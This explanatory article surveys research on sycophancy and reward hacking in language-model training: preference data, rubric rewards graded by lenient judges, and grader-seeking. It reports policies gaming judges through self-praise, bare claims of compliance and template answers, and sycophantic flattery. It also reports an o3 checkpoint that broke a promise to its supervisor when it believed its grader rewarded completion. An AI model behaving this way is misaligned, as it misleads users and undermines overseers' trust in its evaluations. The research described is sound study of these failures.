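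OpenAI could test this explanation by training versions of the model that each leave out one change and comparing how sycophantic they are. It reports no such experiment in either account, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs reward. OpenAI was even less sure about the role of memory. It had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

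It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. In April, OpenAI described them as one of the signals it already used to teach its models, but in May it said the update had introduced an additional reward based on them. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another way, such as to select training examples.

### Earlier evidence from preference models

Eighteen months before the update, Anthropic researchers tested whether human feedback encourages sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were all sycophantic. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

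The team then looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and a logistic regression used these features to predict which answer annotators preferred. The regression predicted 71.3% of preferences correctly on new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Annotators also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

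Sharma and colleagues examined the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and compared the scores of answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected the misconception. The agreeing answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Much of this may have been due to detail, because the bare corrections explained nothing. Corrections that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive, since the team had used another reward model to pick each one from 4,096 samples.

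Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, the policy increasingly gave warmer feedback on work users said they liked and repeated users' mistakes more often. In best-of-N sampling with up to 32 answers, however, two of the three kinds of sycophancy the team measured became less common. Sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning, so earlier training must also contribute. When the team added a request for truthful answers before each conversation the reward model scored, best-of-N sampling produced less sycophantic answers than it did without the request.

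Other reward models may not have the same fault. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) found that the model Starling-LM gave clearly sycophantic feedback on poems. Reinforcement learning against its reward model had barely increased this sycophancy, so most of it must have come from somewhere else.

Agreement is often the right response, and Sharma and colleagues' regression did not separate justified agreement from flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated them in three datasets. A language model labelled the user's claim as valid, false, contested or one of several other types, and rated how far each answer agreed with it. In HH-RLHF, annotators preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Arena votes and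 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries.

Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. But when a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Arena votes, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena voters judge answers to their own messages, as ChatGPT users do when they click thumbs up or thumbs down. This may partly explain the larger gap, though the datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions.

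### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, and planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early. It also said it would revise how it used feedback in training to emphasise users' long-term satisfaction.

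OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. But if OpenAI discarded the ratings, it would lose an easily collected source of information about real failures. Long-term satisfaction may be a better target, but it takes longer to measure, and a user can be satisfied with bad advice for a long time.

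For GPT-5, its next major model, OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

| Model | Sycophancy score on fixed prompts (lower is better) |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, main model | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 |

In early tests with real traffic, the main model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. These are large improvements, but the sycophancy score is also a proxy reward, and the system card does not establish that the evaluations and training used different graders. *GPT-5s Are Alive* raises the related objection that penalising obvious flattery may teach a model to flatter more subtly. If the same grader was used for both, any subtle flattery it missed in training would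 also go undetected in the evaluations.

### Measurements in 2026

Reducing sycophancy can also go too far. In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, its term for answers that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A developer who measured only sycophancy would not notice the increase.

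Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes how the company tests for a wide range of such behaviours. In about 4,100 sessions per model, an investigator model creates a situation and probes the target's behaviour, and a judge model scores the transcript on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on the scenarios. Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When it judged the harm to be low, it more often obeyed system prompts that told it to assert something it knew to be false. A test of flattery towards users might not detect this deference to an operator's instructions.

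Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested OpenAI's suspicion about memory. They gave 14 models from several companies about 3,300 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement, with and without a paragraph describing the user. A description that matched the user raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of a different person made little difference. The users were synthetic and the descriptions sat directly before the message, so the effect of ChatGPT's actual memory could be smaller.

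The same team found that a reward can encourage sycophancy even when it uses no human ratings. They asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions that rewarded answers for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. Under the "social harmony" instructions, the judge had to reward answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the team used GRPO to train one 3-billion-parameter Llama policy on these instructions and another on instructions that favoured the opposite value.

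| Training step | Extra inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

By step 1,000 the gap was positive for all 20 values, and it had grown at every check. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had chosen values likely to produce this result, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions. Inappropriate agreement was only slightly higher with the chosen values (39.9%) than with a judge given neutral instructions (37.9%).

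## Rubric rewards graded by a language model

Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed what their judge rewarded by rewriting its grading instructions, which applied to every prompt. With a rubric, the instructions are a list of weighted criteria for a single prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

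Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Some rubrics also list faults, and an answer earns a fault's weight by avoiding it.

Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Paying experts to write rubrics for the thousands of prompts in a training run is too expensive, so developers usually have a language model write them.

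### Grading a letter to a landlord

A user might ask for a letter telling their landlord that they will move out early, under a lease that requires 60 days' notice. Letter A includes the date of writing, the moving date and the number of days between them. Letter B includes the moving date, but its only sentence about the notice period is "This letter fully satisfies the notice requirement in my lease."

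| Criterion | Weight | Letter A | Letter B, strict judge | Letter B, lenient judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States the moving date | 3 | Met | Met | Met |
| Shows that the tenant is giving 60 days' notice | 3 | Met | Not met | Met |
| Offers to help find a new tenant | 2 | Not met | Met | Met |
| Asks when the landlord will return the deposit | 1 | Met | Met | Met |
| Is polite | 1 | Met | Met | Met |
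| Reward | | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The lenient judge accepts the claim in letter B that it meets a requirement, and this one mistake reverses the ranking. Reinforcement learning would then make such claims more common, since writing that a letter meets a requirement is easier than making it do so.

A reward can also go wrong when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose letter C meets all five criteria but also threatens the landlord with a law that doesn't exist. No criterion covers invented laws, so even the strict judge gives it 1.0.

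### The case for rubrics

When a rubric reward rises, the developer can see which criteria the policy has started to meet, whereas a scalar reward model gives only a single score. A rubric also limits what can earn reward. For example, a criterion about notice periods gives no credit for bold text if the judge applies it literally.

Rubric rewards help when the best example answers come from a stronger model than the policy, because a Bradley–Terry reward model may learn to recognise the stronger model's style instead of the quality of its answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Chasing the Tail* that adding 5,000 such answers to 5,000 of the policy's own did not make their Bradley–Terry model a better training signal. They acknowledge that others have succeeded with millions of examples, so the advantage of rubrics is clearest in fields such as healthcare, where preference data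 are scarce.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated which ranking errors do the most damage. They assume that training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, and that the true quality of the starting policy's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The reward model's scores are spread the same way but may go to the wrong answers. The trained policy's win rate against the starting policy is then

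$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

where q(u) is the true quality of an answer that scores u, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The factor e^(u/β) gives by far the most weight to answers with high scores.

With β = 0.1, a reward model that ranks every answer correctly produces a win rate of 90%. Reversing the order of the worse half of the answers lowers this by only 0.2 points, while reversing the better half lowers it to about 60%. The KL divergence is 1.3 nats in all three cases. This is consistent with Wen and colleagues' experiments, in which pairs of very good and middling answers were the most useful for predicting PPO results. But the calculation assumes that the score depends only on true quality, so it doesn't cover a reward model that prefers the longer of two equally good answers.

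To help rubrics rank the best answers more accurately, Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 two strong answers to the same prompt and asked it to turn their differences into new criteria. In one example, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about the need for urgent imaging, which only one answer met. The team repeated this process with the two answers that scored highest under each revised rubric.

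They then used the rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO. The table shows how often the trained policy beat Qwen3-8B on medical prompts, and how often the rubrics picked the better answer when both were strong or both were weak. Ties count as errors, which is why some accuracies are below 50%.

| Answers used to refine the rubrics | Policy's win rate | Accuracy, strong answers | Accuracy, weak answers |
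| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21.7% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One pair from a good model | 22.4% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One pair from a great model | 26.5% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four pairs from a great model | 31.4% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four pairs from various great models | 34.4% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Accuracy on strong answers mostly rises with the win rate, as the theory predicts, but the last row has the highest win rate and slightly lower accuracy than the row above it. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. This design, adapted from Gao and colleagues, can't reveal faults in GPT-4.1's own judgements. In longer runs, the refined rubrics delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it.

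### Judges that give credit too easily

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the judge's errors separately from the rubric's. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts, using one of two language models as the judge. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in each domain.

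Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that all three panel members reject. Because the judge and the panel use the same rubric, a missing criterion cannot cause this disagreement.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
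| gpt-oss-120b | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weaker judge, about two thirds of the newly earned credit was for criteria that the panel considered unmet. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score was still rising at the final checkpoint. Exploitation grew about as much in policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters as in the 7-billion-parameter one, so the experiment does not reproduce NVIDIA's observation that larger policies exploit a reward model more.

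The team sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from all four main runs by cause. In 36%, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as giving one of two required facts. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer had not stated, as the lenient judge did with letter B. In the remaining 29%, the answer covered roughly the right topic but not the specific point. The weaker judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, in almost the same proportions.

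A panel of leading models is expensive to run throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In each run, the gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, whereas the weaker judge's reward kept rising almost to the end. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training.

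### A judge with a known bias

In an ordinary run, researchers can't tell exactly how much of a judge's score is bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score as

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

where r_true is true quality, B is the judge's combined biases and ε is random noise. They define reward hacking as training that raises the average of B while average true quality stays level or falls.

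The team could not observe the true reward, r_true, so they used an ordinary judge's score as the reference and deliberately added a bias to the training reward. A second judge checked each answer for one feature and added 0.5 to the reward if it was present. The four features were particular words, a fixed format, a blessing and explicit self-praise. The team trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus separately on instruction-following prompts and on HealthBench, for a total of eight runs.

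Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight cases, starting between step 68 and step 478. It started sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, probably because training reinforced the feature along with those answers. On the instruction-following prompts, the policy began exploiting the bonus for particular words at step 116 and the bonus for self-praise at step 478. No hacking appeared with the blessing bonus on instruction following or the format bonus on HealthBench, perhaps because the policy rarely produced those features there.

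| Policy | Instruction following | HealthBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained without a bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Self-praise did the most damage, leaving both policies worse than before training. A general chat benchmark could fail to show this. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising policy from the instruction-following run scored 10.5, while the policy trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge shares some of the preferences that the policies learned to exploit.

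The bonus was large, since the team counted any answer with a reference score above 0.5 as a success. Natural biases are probably smaller and may take longer to exploit. The reference judge also has its own biases, which the experiment's measure of quality includes.

### Accurate grading of an incomplete rubric

A better judge would not have solved the problem with letter C. To look for that kind of failure, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the policy from the medical run that used the stronger judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when grading with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without them.

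On a seven-point scale, the judges without rubrics rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

The content of the rubrics is a plausible explanation. About 90% of their weight goes to criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% goes to criteria that check for errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong. During training, the share of criteria the policy met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this is a correlation, and they did not test whether changing the weights would help.

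HealthBench may share the flaw, because about 76% of the weight in its rubrics also rewards responses for including particular content. The steady rise in the HealthBench score under the stronger judge is therefore weaker evidence of quality than it first appears.

Individual rubrics can contain strange criteria. The medical rubrics come from RubricHub, a collection made largely by language models. One has 16 criteria for a question about the typical age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. An answer loses credit if it lacks the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, or a section titled "Upper Age Limit". The same rubric also rewards a brief, direct answer.

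One remedy is to grade the whole answer as well as its parts. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines a rubric score with a judge's overall rating and, where a prompt sets checkable limits such as a word count, a program's check of those limits. The judge can give half credit for a criterion that is partly met. Used this way, an open Qwen model scored 85.1 on RewardBench 2, up from 80.0 as an ordinary judge and slightly above Skywork's 84.1. All four policies trained with the combined reward improved on tests of instruction following, chat and writing. The overall rating can penalise faults that no criterion mentions, but it brings back some of the opacity that rubrics were meant to avoid.

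### Two judges and a changing rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) use a second judge to detect reward hacking during training. They trained Qwen3 policies on RubricHub's medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini supplying the reward. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers to separate test questions. Claude costs about 20 times as much per token, which is affordable for occasional checks but not for grading every training answer.

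On the medical questions, both scores rose at first. Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. A constant difference in leniency between the judges could explain the gap, but not why one score fell while the other rose. The comparison can still mislead if the stronger judge's errors change as the policy's style changes, so Yang and colleagues also read the answers. Late in training, many were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

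Yang and colleagues argue that such templates earn high rewards because the same criteria apply at every training step, and generic ones such as "well-organized" recur across prompts. To counter this, they leave out a random selection of each rubric's criteria and change the selection at every step. They compute the rewards for all 16 answers to a prompt from the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. The judge grades the full rubric anyway, so dropping criteria requires no extra grading.

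Suppose answers A and B each score 3 points more than answer C. A's lead comes from one criterion with weight 3, and B's comes from three criteria with weight 1. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 1.5 points, but the variance is 2.25 for A's lead and 0.75 for B's. The reward for a trick that satisfies one important criterion is therefore less reliable than the reward for a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

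The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600 for the policy with 8 billion parameters. "Wrongly credited" is the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected.

| Criteria dropped | Medical: Claude's score | Medical: wrongly credited | Science: Claude's score | Science: wrongly credited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
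| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The peaks were similar, at 67.5% without dropout and 69.8% with it, so a developer who could find the peak and stop there would gain much less from dropout. In the medical runs, dropping 60% of the criteria was worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

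Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together removes the requirement half the time, which raised Claude's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across two subjects and three policy sizes. Nearly every result comes from a single run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

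Dropout leaves the wording of the rubric unchanged and never adds a missing criterion. It would do nothing about letter C's invented law.

### Attacking rubrics before training

A developer can look for gaps in a rubric before any policy trains on it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents 169 tasks in which the user demands a conclusion that the supplied evidence can't support. A language model writes a rubric from the task and the evidence. Claude Opus 5 then reads the rubric and tries to write a high-scoring answer, honest or not. The rubric fails if this answer makes an unsupported claim and scores at least as high as an honest one.

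In one task, the user asked for a single percentage for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence included no prevention trials. One rubric had a criterion that gave full marks for answering "0.0%", as though the lack of trials proved that ivermectin has no effect. The attacking answer said 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that explained the missing evidence scored 36.

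Across 150 tasks, rubrics from 11 models failed between 8% and 26% of the time, depending on the model. On 45 of the hardest tasks, telling the models to reward faithful use of evidence lowered the failure rate of Claude Sonnet 5's rubrics from 67% to 49%. Rubrics based on the benchmark's notes about what the evidence supports never failed on these 45 tasks, so sound rubrics are possible for them.

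The rates depend heavily on which model decides whether an answer is dishonest. For the same 45 attacks, the failure rate was 33% when Claude Opus 5 decided, 67% when a Gemini model did and 76% when a GPT model did. The attacker also sees the rubric. A policy in training normally does not, so it has to find the same weakness by trial and error, though it gets many more attempts.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses similar attacks to repair rubrics. In its method, RubricArmor, one model writes a flawed answer that meets every criterion, such as one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. If a separate judge confirms that the flaw is serious, another model revises the rubric until the answer loses credit. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

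On nine sets of preference pairs, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for rubrics refined with the *Chasing the Tail* method. When a model was asked to describe possible flaws without writing an actual answer, the average was only 71.7%. The average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7 on one set of pairs, so the gain came mainly from better criteria rather than longer rubrics.

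The team also trained three policies on 2,000 prompts with each kind of rubric. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all of those that adjusted for length or style. This is indirect evidence of less reward hacking. Every repair requires each criterion to cover a single requirement, which should also prevent some of the partial-credit errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found. Repairing the rubric can't fix a judge that accepts bare assertions, and if the judge that confirms flaws is wrong, the revised rubric will contain its mistake.

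### What a policy learns about its grader

A policy can learn to add self-praise without representing the judge at all, because answers with self-praise earn more reward. A more capable policy might infer what its grader rewards and aim for that, which is called reward-seeking. These two kinds of policy are hard to tell apart, and a reward-seeking policy looks the same as a well-trained one when the grader rewards what the developer wants.

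Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believes about its grader to test whether it favours the grader over users or developers. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader prefers one thing and users or developers prefer the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies follow the grader's supposed preference, the model gives more weight to the grader than to the other party.

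The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They looked at harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 kinds of coding task. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, the results changed comparatively little during training, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to the documents.

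In another test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The documents described the grader as rewarding task completion and OpenAI's leadership as wanting honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
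| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise almost as often before reading any documents, so the main change was that it became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. This happened even though the same documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring completion. Good behaviour in a test may likewise depend on what the model thinks the test rewards.

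The result suggests that an assistant trained for helpfulness could do well on evaluations without serving users equally well elsewhere. For example, it might avoid flattery only where it expects a grader to penalise it. But the o3 run was not RLHF for chat, and the grader in the documents was an automated code grader. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested, and note that a model trained by RLHF may be more aware of rewards in conversation than in code. Their results do not establish that learned rewards or rubrics make an assistant favour its grader's preferences over those of users. A direct test would apply the same method to checkpoints from an RLHF run, using documents in which the reward model's preferences conflict with users' preferences.
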